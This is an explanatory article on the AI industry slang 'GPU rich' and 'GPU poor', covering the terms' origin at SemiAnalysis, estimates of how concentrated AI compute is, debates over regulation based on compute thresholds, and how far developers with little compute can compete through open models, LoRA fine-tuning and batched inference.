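# "GPU rich" and "GPU poor": SemiAnalysis slang and the debate over who has AI compute

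## What do "GPU rich" and "GPU poor" mean, and where did the terms come from?

"GPU rich" and "GPU poor" are AI industry slang for having a lot or a little of the hardware used to train and run AI models. Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis introduced both terms in the newsletter post *Google Gemini Eats The World* (28 August 2023). They set the threshold for "rich" at 20,000 of Nvidia's best chips and used "poor" mostly as a criticism. People have since used the terms to argue that a few firms hold most of the computing power, that nobody else can compete with them, and that whoever holds the most will lead. How to test those claims depends partly on what the terms mean, which has changed a good deal since 2023.

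### Chips, compute and the shortage of 2023

The GPU (graphics processing unit) started out as a chip for drawing computer-game images. Nvidia coined the name in 1999. Dow's *What is a GPU these days, 25 years later* describes how the word has come to cover AI accelerators and even whole racks of data-center equipment. GPUs suit AI because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once.

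One such step of arithmetic is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The Nvidia data-center chips that matter for the 2023 debate are the A100 and its successor, the H100. Patel gave their speeds in *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, a November 2023 interview on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. At the 16-bit precision common in AI work, he put the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP per second and the H100 at about 1,000 trillion. "Compute" is the industry's word for the total capacity of this kind that a developer can use to train, run and experiment with models. It includes capacity from chips that are not GPUs, especially Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs).

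By the summer of 2023, H100s were very hard to get. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI, quoted by VentureBeat, said that who was getting them had become the "top gossip" of Silicon Valley. He was sharing a blog post that roughly estimated total demand at 432,000 H100s, worth about $15 billion at $35,000 each. It estimated that OpenAI wanted 50,000, the chatbot startup Inflection 22,000, Meta perhaps 25,000, and the big cloud companies 30,000 each. The author called these figures "total ballparks", and they counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for its tenant. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia executive, told VentureBeat that "shortage" was the wrong word because Nvidia was building plenty and the backlog was in small components on the circuit board. The distinction made little practical difference to buyers without early orders. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had been supplying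 H100s since April and did not expect Google to offer them before the fourth quarter.

Academics had long complained about unequal access to compute. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) called the gap between large technology firms and elite universities on one side and hundreds of lesser universities on the other the "compute divide". *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language researchers, measured the inequality two months before the slang appeared. Of the 229 people who reported how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. The fifteen people with more than 100 accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. Together, the 229 had about 11,200 GPUs, little more than half the number SemiAnalysis would soon require for a single firm to count as GPU rich.

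### The post of 28 August 2023

Most of the post was about Google, whose forthcoming Gemini model Patel and Nishball expected to use far more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. They first divided developers into rich and poor as background. They wrote that access to compute "is a bimodal distribution", meaning that most developers have either a lot of it or a little, with few in between.

The upper hump consisted of "a handful of firms" with 20,000 or more A100 or H100 GPUs, where an individual researcher could get hundreds or thousands of chips for a side project. They said OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Elon Musk's X and Meta had the most compute per researcher, and expected a few of these, along with several Chinese firms, to pass 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. They did not explain why they chose 20,000, but it matches Patel's estimate, in the Latent Space interview, of how many A100s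 OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A firm with that many GPUs could in principle have repeated that training run, the best known at the time.

Researchers had begun to boast about these GPU counts, and Meta was using its own to recruit. Patel later told Latent Space about a startup employee at a party who was thrilled to have 512 H100s on the way. By Patel's count, Nvidia was selling about 530,000 H100s that quarter.

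The GPU poor included "a whole host of startups and open-source researchers". Patel and Nishball objected to how these people spent their time as much as to how few GPUs they had. They complained that too many were struggling to fine-tune models (give a finished model some further training) on cards with too little memory, or chasing places on leaderboards that measured almost nothing useful. They also counted European startups and the government-backed Jules Verne supercomputer among the GPU poor, along with three well-known companies: Hugging Face, which hosts open models; Databricks, a data company that had bought the model-training startup MosaicML for $1.3 billion; and Together, which rents out compute and serves open models. They were pessimistic about the prospects of all three companies.

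Those three companies are an odd fit, since each had or expected far more chips than any hobbyist. Together had 4,424 H100s running by late 2023, according to Latent Space. Patel and Nishball still suggested that the three "may be the most GPU-poor groups out there" because they had changed the measure without saying so. Their threshold of 20,000 was a number of chips, but they judged Hugging Face, Databricks and Together by chips per first-rate researcher, and by chips relative to each firm's ambitions and its customers' demand.

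Total GPUs and GPUs per researcher can rank firms differently. Suppose one firm has 5,000 GPUs and ten researchers, and another has 20,000 GPUs and 400 researchers. Only the second is GPU rich by the count, but the first has 500 GPUs per researcher and the second has 50. Patel and Nishball set no cutoff for the ratio, and they admitted to knowing only the count for the Chinese firms. They called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world chiefly because of its TPUs, but the count leaves these out because its threshold is in A100s and H100s.

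### How big the gap was

A worked example gives a sense of scale. Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, in its largest version. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token: two to run the text through the model and four to work out how each parameter should change. The total is

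6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Latent Space estimated that this run would take about 43 days and cost about $2 million on Hugging Face's training service, which then offered at most 1,000 GPUs. The estimate excluded any work on the data. These figures imply about 226 trillion useful FLOP per second from each chip, which is 23% of the quoted speed of an H100 or 72% of that of an A100. The H100 figure is more plausible. If the speed per chip stays fixed, the run time is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs.

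| GPUs | Where the number comes from | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | More than 62% of the surveyed language researchers had | 14.7 years |
| 512 | The startup employee's boast | 84 days |
| 1,000 | Hugging Face's largest option | 43 days |
| 4,424 | Together in late 2023 | 10 days |
| 20,000 | The GPU-rich threshold | 2 days |
| 100,000 | What Meta was putting online | 10 hours |

Assuming equal speed per chip overstates how fast large clusters are. Chips that work together have to exchange results constantly, and the more of them there are, the more time they lose to this and to breakdowns. The top row is also unrealistic, because training a model of this size would not normally fit in the memory of eight GPUs.

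For someone who rents by the hour, the runs in each row cost about the same. One thousand GPUs for 43 days and 20,000 GPUs for two days both come to about a million GPU-hours, which rent for a little under $2 each. But the firm with more GPUs gets its answer six weeks earlier, and in that time it can try twenty variations or train one model with twenty times the computation. This is presumably why Patel and Nishball cared so much about chips per researcher, which determines how many ideas a team can test.

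### From insult to badge

The terms caught on through a public argument. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked "that SemiAnalysis guy" on X for publishing Google's "internal marketing/recruiting chart". Patel replied the next day that the data came from one of Google's suppliers and that SemiAnalysis had made the chart itself. He attached a crude meme, captioned "Sundar to the GPU-poors", in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appears to force-feed milk to Altman.

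Within about two days of publication, one of the people who had coined "GPU-poor" was applying it to OpenAI, which was on the rich list and well above his own threshold, because Google had more compute. The post's subtitle, which referred to compute resources "That Make Everyone Look GPU-Poor", had already suggested this looser use.

Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023) sorted the named companies into the two groups and added a third, a "small in-between group" of Cohere, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Patel and Nishball had mentioned these three only in passing, as big buyers of compute who were not making their money back. The extra category suggests that "bimodal" was not quite accurate, since a firm with, say, 10,000 H100s did not clearly belong to either group.

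The startup fal then made caps that read "GPU poor" and "GPU rich". The hosts of Latent Space, who held a conference that autumn, called them the "hottest swag" of the event. One of each was on the table when they interviewed Patel in November. They credited him with coining the terms and jokingly asked whether there was a "GPU poor is beautiful" manifesto. Rickard's *Strategies for the GPU-Poor*, published before the interview or soon after, is close to one. It builds business advice on the label, including the rule "No GPUs before Product-Market Fit", meaning that a startup should find customers before it buys chips.

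*The Four Wars of the AI Stack* (2024), a January 2024 issue of the newsletter AI News, announced a recap of the previous month that sorted the industry's news into four conflicts: "The War of the GPU Rich/Poor" and fights over training data, over models that handle images and sound, and over the tools that developers build around models. The accompanying Latent Space podcast episode, also called *The Four Wars of the AI Stack*, shows that the phrase had already drifted from its original meaning. The hosts spent much of that "war" on a price war between companies that run open models for paying customers, which has little to do with who owns 20,000 GPUs. After the French startup Mistral released its Mixtral model, one host recalled, the price of running it fell by about 90% in a week, and Together fell out publicly with a rival, Anyscale, over whose service was faster. The host who devised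 the scheme conceded that there might be "a better way to classify that".

By July 2024, researchers were using the insult in a paper's title as a plain description of themselves. In *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor*, Ormerod and Kwako (2024) tested whether small open-weight models could grade school essays and short answers. They used "GPU poor" for people with "modest, consumer-grade hardware", such as one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and included "most of us educational researchers" in that group. They stored each model's parameters in a compressed 4-bit form and trained only a small set of added parameters, so fine-tuning needed less than 8 gigabytes of memory. The results were adequate but fell short of the best existing systems. Ormerod and Kwako presented fine-tuning on cards with little memory as an advantage of their approach, whereas Patel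 and Nishball had called more or less the same work a counterproductive use of researchers' skills.

"GPU poor" probably caught on partly because it applied to nearly everyone, and its inventor also used it for OpenAI, so people did not stay offended for long. The label was also useful, because "for the GPU-poor" is a short way to say that a method will run on hardware the reader might own.

### Uses since 2024

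The meaning has shifted, and the number was the first thing to go. In early 2024 most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft. Inflection had about 22,000 H100s, enough to clear the 2023 threshold, but a host of Latent Space described it as GPU rich only by the standards of startups and added that "there's always somebody who's more GPU rich than you." The glossary entry Envisioning's *GPU-Poor* now defines the term as having too few GPUs to train or run competitive models, with no threshold at all. (It also dates the term to 2022, without citing any use from that year.)

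SemiAnalysis has since used "GPU rich" more loosely. The subtitle of *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), published in July 2025, refers to "GPU Rich Western Neoclouds". Neoclouds are companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs, so the term had come to cover them as well as the developers who train models. The same article called Anthropic, which was on the 2023 rich list, "compute constrained", although Amazon was supplying it with more than half a million of its own Trainium chips. Demand for Anthropic's coding tools had outgrown its hardware, and the speed at which one of its models produced text had dropped by 40%. Anthropic had far more chips than it needed to count as rich by the 2023 measure, but too few to meet customer demand, the standard by which Hugging Face had been called GPU poor.

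There are fewer dated uses from 2026. *Puro-2B*, an August 2026 paper on training a small language model cheaply, is similarly self-mocking but doesn't use the exact phrase. Its full title describes a "Poor Lab's" version of an existing model, trained on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, for under $5,090. Hugging Face has turned the old boasting contest into an official profile feature. According to its *Hardware* documentation page, users can list the chips they own, and a badge on their profile then displays their estimated total computing power.

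SemiAnalysis seems to have largely stopped using the terms. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a new shortage and compares the market with that of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't use the slang. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and half the providers that the firm asked for 64 older GPUs had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* separates hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centers) and big AI labs from all other renters. Startups in the second group may be "cash rich" and still struggle to get the clusters they want, whereas in 2023 the analysts mostly blamed the GPU poor for not raising or spending enough.

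The unit for measuring wealth in compute has also changed. Of twelve titles on the SemiAnalysis site from October and November 2026, none contains "GPU rich" or "GPU poor", and those about scale use gigawatts of electrical power. Titles are thin evidence about a whole vocabulary, but cluster sizes also suggest the change. A 50-megawatt cluster, which SemiAnalysis gives as an ordinary size for an AI lab's long-term rental contract, holds about 24,000 GPUs of a much faster generation than the H100, so one such contract would exceed the 2023 threshold for "GPU rich".

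Not every small firm is short of compute now. In early December 2026, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on to others rented servers they could not use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

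## How concentrated is AI compute, and what is argued from that?

Patel and Nishball gave no data for their claim that access to compute is bimodal. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI chips. By these estimates, a handful of companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and their share is growing. But the estimates don't show two separate groups, and the ranking depends on whether one counts the chips a company owns or the chips it uses.

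### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then divides the total among buyers. To add up different chips, its researchers convert each type into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Many inputs are uncertain, so the researchers run the calculation repeatedly with values drawn from plausible ranges and report the median.

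Epoch AI reports that, by this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million from TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

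The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggled chips seem too few to change the overall distribution much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and 100,000 H100s would be half a percent of the world's stock. The unit is a bigger weakness, because an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed but not memory or software. Epoch AI therefore considers the conversion most accurate for training and rougher for other work.

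### Who uses them

Owners rent out much of their compute, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the owner's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) adds a second set of estimates, for the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who mostly owns it |
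|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is based on electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its data-center capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converts that capacity into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips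 follows what Nvidia was selling each year, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper, either of which could help explain the gap. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

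Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably used under half. The operational total depends on how quickly chips are installed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The newer estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one. The five developers' combined share was therefore likely under half, but it could have been slightly over half if installation is slow.

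The rest probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and systems that recommend content, generate images or do biology. The leaders' share may rise. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If the two largest users started with 20% of the world's compute and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration but doubts that the leaders can keep up the pace, since they would soon be buying most of the chips the industry can make.

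### Is a lab that rents rich?

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, so they would rank near the bottom by ownership, but they are first and third in the table above. Patel and Nishball put both on their rich list in 2023, so they must have been counting access.

Access is a better measure than ownership of who can train a large model, because a long-term renter decides what its chips do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which calls the company's compute "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic can move capacity between paying customers and research. Google owns far more chips than OpenAI rents, but it also has to supply its cloud customers and advertising business, so its AI lab may well have had less compute than OpenAI.

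Renting carries risks that owning doesn't. The supplier may be a rival. Anthropic gets compute from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renters also commit years ahead. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. It will owe that rent even if demand falls. Anthropic's IPO filing also shows plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), so the distinction between owners and renters may become less clear.

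A large renter therefore belongs among the GPU rich, with a less secure position than an owner of the same size.

### Two groups or a long slope?

Epoch AI names only the largest holders and groups everyone else under "Other", so its figures can't fully test the "bimodal" claim. The largest holders do look spread along a range rather than clustered together. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, Meta 2.3 million and xAI roughly 600,000. About a fifth of the world's compute belonged to holders other than the hyperscalers, the Chinese companies and xAI, including CoreWeave and other mid-sized cloud firms.

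Research papers provide data on the low end of the distribution. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, because a few very large projects pulled up the average. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, the distribution had a single peak and a long right tail: 36% reported one or two GPUs, about 52% three to eight, and 12% nine or more.

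Some companies fall between a university lab and a hyperscaler, such as Together, which had 4,424 H100s in 2023. The distribution might still show a second peak if someone counted only the firms that train large models, but these sources contain no such count. On the present evidence, compute is extremely unequal but doesn't divide naturally into two groups, and any line between rich and poor is a choice. The line of 20,000 H100s is also out of date. It equals a thousandth of the stock sold by the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest user in the table, had 30 times as much.

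### What happened to universities

*The De-democratization of AI*, which named the "compute divide", also tried to show that hardware had caused it, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. In 2012 a model trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and methods that relied heavily on GPUs soon dominated AI research. Other areas of computer science changed much less, so the paper used them to estimate what AI conferences would have looked like without that shift. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, the top 50 universities published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. The new methods also required data and scarce specialists, so the comparison can link the change to those methods but can't show that compute caused all of it.

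*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academics' share of compute-intensive research has fallen. Among 650 notable models, academic labs made about 65% of those in the top quarter for training compute in the early 2010s, and about 10% in the early 2020s. The paper also counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers across 25 topics. Where such terms rose by 10%, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.7%, and in language modeling by 2.8%.

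Counting words is an indirect way to measure hardware. Some academics may also have left crowded topics because they preferred newer questions. Many switched to studying models that companies had released. The number of papers about Google's BERT language model at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

Chen et al. and Hao et al. seem to disagree about whether having fewer GPUs makes the remaining research less influential, but they differ mostly in emphasis. To measure each paper's computing capability, Chen et al. multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest reported setup by their peak speed. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84 to 90% of the reported capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the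 same topic from the same year. Adding hardware to the statistical model increased the share of citation variation it explained by less than half a percentage point.

Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 accepted papers from eight conferences and found that greater access to GPUs was associated with more acceptances and citations. They also wrote that more GPUs do not inherently bring more impact. Their evidence on acceptance is thin because only one of the eight conferences publishes its rejected papers, and at that conference the accepted and rejected papers had very similar distributions of hardware.

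The remaining difference probably comes from what each team compared. Hao and colleagues looked at patterns across institutions, and an institution with many GPUs usually also has famous researchers and good connections. Chen and colleagues compared papers within a topic and adjusted for conference, team size and number of organizations, which removes some of those advantages. Comparing within topics also removes part of the effect that Besiroglu and colleagues were measuring, because it can't detect whether a lack of GPUs pushes researchers out of language modeling and into topics that need less compute. Hao's and Chen's teams both relied on authors to report their hardware, and only about 17% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection gave a GPU count.

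Many researchers with four GPUs have written highly cited papers, but they can't train a frontier model to find out why it behaves as it does. This limit matters more for the first of the two arguments that people draw from the concentration of compute.

### The argument about power and scrutiny

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has long argued that concentrated power is one of the main risks of AI. He told a US House committee in June 2023 that open science and open-source AI make companies more accountable and prevent "black box" systems. His company hosts open models, so it would benefit from more openness, but public bodies without that interest share his concern. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, warns that decisions "made in a handful of boardrooms" could shape AI worldwide. The OECD observes that companies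 have repeatedly challenged one another for the lead in model capabilities. It still expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because a handful of companies may gain a decisive advantage from preferential partnerships with the leading chip suppliers and cloud providers. The concern covers owners of compute as well as AI labs, because a startup with a better model still has to rent compute, and the five largest owners hold most of it.

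Another argument is that concentrated compute makes AI harder for outsiders to scrutinize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Outside scientists can't afford to repeat such a training run, so they can't check the decisions that went into it. Companies also have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. Besiroglu and colleagues add that companies are less open about their work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 81% of all-academic teams released their code, and the researchers' statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for all-company teams.

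How much this matters depends on what outsiders need to do. Many checks require only a finished model, and a university can study an open-weight model on modest hardware, as the work on BERT showed. Besiroglu and colleagues also suggest independent audits and special access for researchers, neither of which requires a university to own a large cluster. Questions about training are harder to answer this way because someone has to train the model again to learn, for example, whether different data would have made it safer.

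The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that when a few models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, one fault can spread to all of them. Distributing chips more widely would reduce this risk only if customers then chose a wider range of models.

### The argument that few actors are easier to watch

Some people who work on AI governance see an opportunity for oversight in the same facts. Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need buildings and power. According to earlier work that Gan summarizes, outsiders can detect and count compute, monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a research project aims to make a model safer or more capable. Monitoring the owners of compute would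 also cover more of it than monitoring labs, since the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while five owners held 71%.

Two laws already base some of their rules for AI developers on training compute. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

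The Llama 2 run described earlier took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twelfth of the EU threshold. At the chip speed in that example, 1,000 GPUs would take 17 months to reach the EU threshold and 14 years to reach California's. With 20,000 GPUs, it would take 26 days and a little over eight months. California's threshold therefore covers roughly the firms that Patel and Nishball would have called rich in 2023 and excludes almost every university and small startup.

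In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, objected to such thresholds because the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let small models outperform older, larger ones, and techniques applied after training can add capabilities while barely raising the FLOP count. A fixed threshold may therefore burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Growth in hardware also makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. If OpenAI could have devoted its whole end-2025 fleet to one training run at the speed used above, it would have passed California's threshold in about three days.

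Lennart Heim, one of Besiroglu's co-authors, and Leonie Koessler gave the usual reply in a paper of the same year. They conceded that compute is a crude proxy for risk and proposed it only as a first filter. A developer can estimate the FLOP a training run will use before it starts, and regulators can check the figure easily. The precautions should then depend on tests of the finished model. The EU law partly follows this approach, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

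The reply is convincing for finding frontier companies, which still have the most compute. It is weaker against Hooker's concern about dangerous small models, and developments since 2024 have strengthened her argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers now improve models by using more compute when the models answer questions, which a threshold on training compute misses. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Someone must train the larger model first, so a threshold can still catch it, but the copies may need too little compute for anyone to notice.

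## Can the GPU-poor compete?

Whether the GPU-poor can compete depends on what they are trying to do. Closed models from firms with very large amounts of compute still get the highest scores, so no GPU-poor developer has taken the lead in training frontier models. But developers with much less compute have released open-weight models that match the leaders' earlier scores within months, and other companies use those models to run businesses that look profitable, without training a large model themselves. Much of the argument in 2023 did not distinguish between these goals.

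### Two documents from 2023

SemiAnalysis published the best-known case for the GPU-poor almost four months before it gave them that name. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, reproduced a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. (A "moat" is a lasting advantage over competitors.) Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo.

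The researcher's evidence came from the weeks after someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. Hobbyists got models running on a phone and fine-tuned them on laptops. The researcher wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. One university team spent $300 on a chatbot called Vicuna and reported "parity" with Google's Bard. Another spent $100 on Koala, which users liked at least as much as ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons. The researcher concluded that many people making quick, cheap improvements to small models would outpace a few firms slowly retraining giant ones.

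Patel and Nishball took nearly the opposite view in August. They thought the leaderboards rewarded style more than accuracy, and that hobbyists were fine-tuning small models on data that was too limited and too low in quality. They also complained that the GPU-poor mostly relied on dense models, which use every parameter for every token, because those were the models Meta had given away.

SemiAnalysis advised building mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token, and using speculative decoding, which produces text faster. It also wanted better evaluations, open data for teaching models to follow instructions, and clean training datasets of more than 10 trillion tokens. It saw no way for open source to compete without these.

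SemiAnalysis was right about the evaluations. The Vicuna team had used GPT-4 as the judge, a method that even the Google researcher called suspect. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, later tested models from that period on school mathematics, programming, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The open models of that spring were far behind ChatGPT on these tasks, even if they were pleasant to chat with. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 on the paper's combined scale, while Llama 2, the best open model of mid-2023, scored 39.9.

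### Fine-tuning on a small card

Arithmetic partly explains the complaint about cards with too little memory. During ordinary fine-tuning, a GPU has to store four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next correction, and two running averages that Adam, the usual training method, uses to smooth those corrections. At four bytes per number, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card has 24.

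*LoRA* (2021) introduced a way around this, called low-rank adaptation. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones beside them. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA leaves the grid alone and adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain only 131,072 numbers. The frozen parameters need no gradients or running averages, and two bytes each are enough to store them. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) works out the saving for a 7-billion-parameter model when the added parameters come to 1% of the original ones:

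| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original parameters | 28 GB | 14 GB |
| Added parameters | none | 0.28 GB |
| Gradients | 28 GB | 0.28 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 56 GB | 0.56 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | 15.12 GB |

These totals leave out the intermediate results of the calculation, which grow with the length and number of the training texts. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) includes them and reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs about 60 GB for full fine-tuning and 23 GB with LoRA, which just fits on a gaming card. The full fine-tuning figure is lower than 112 GB, apparently because the study stored every number in two bytes instead of four, which halves the 112 GB to 56 before the intermediate results are added. Compressing the frozen parameters to four bits, as Ormerod and Kwako did for their essay graders, saves more memory.

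LoRA can learn less than full fine-tuning, though. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods by training Llama 2 on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The fully fine-tuned model then solved 26% of a set of programming problems, while LoRA solved 16% with thin grids like those above and 22% with grids sixteen times as wide. After training on a much smaller set of worked mathematics problems, the wider version scored 63%, against 64% for full fine-tuning. LoRA also generally damaged the model's other abilities less. It therefore suits adapting a model to a task better than teaching it a large new body of material. According to the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA also matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

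For small models, LoRA's memory advantage disappears once someone has eight GPUs, because they can split the 112 GB needed for full fine-tuning across them, at 14 GB per GPU. LoRA therefore mattered most to people with fewer than eight, who made up 62% of the language researchers surveyed in 2023. Patel and Nishball's criticism was fair for anyone struggling to do full fine-tuning on one gaming card, but by then LoRA needed less memory and worked for many purposes.

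### Why it costs more to serve one user

Running a finished model favors scale for a different reason. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all of a dense model's parameters from memory. According to Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*, an H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

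Serving a single request requires far fewer operations per byte than the chip can perform. *Memory-Bound Inference* gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model stored in 14 GB. Each parameter occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the chip does about one operation per byte. It must read all 14 GB to generate each token, which takes 4.2 milliseconds. This limits the model to about 238 tokens per second and leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

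An operator with many users can process their requests together, reading each parameter once for all of them. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.33 when one person uses the chip and about 2 cents when a hundred do. The real saving is smaller, because the GPU must also store and read a separate record of each conversation. Still, the difference is large enough that Patel told Latent Space it was "ridiculously dumb" to serve one request at a time on an H100.

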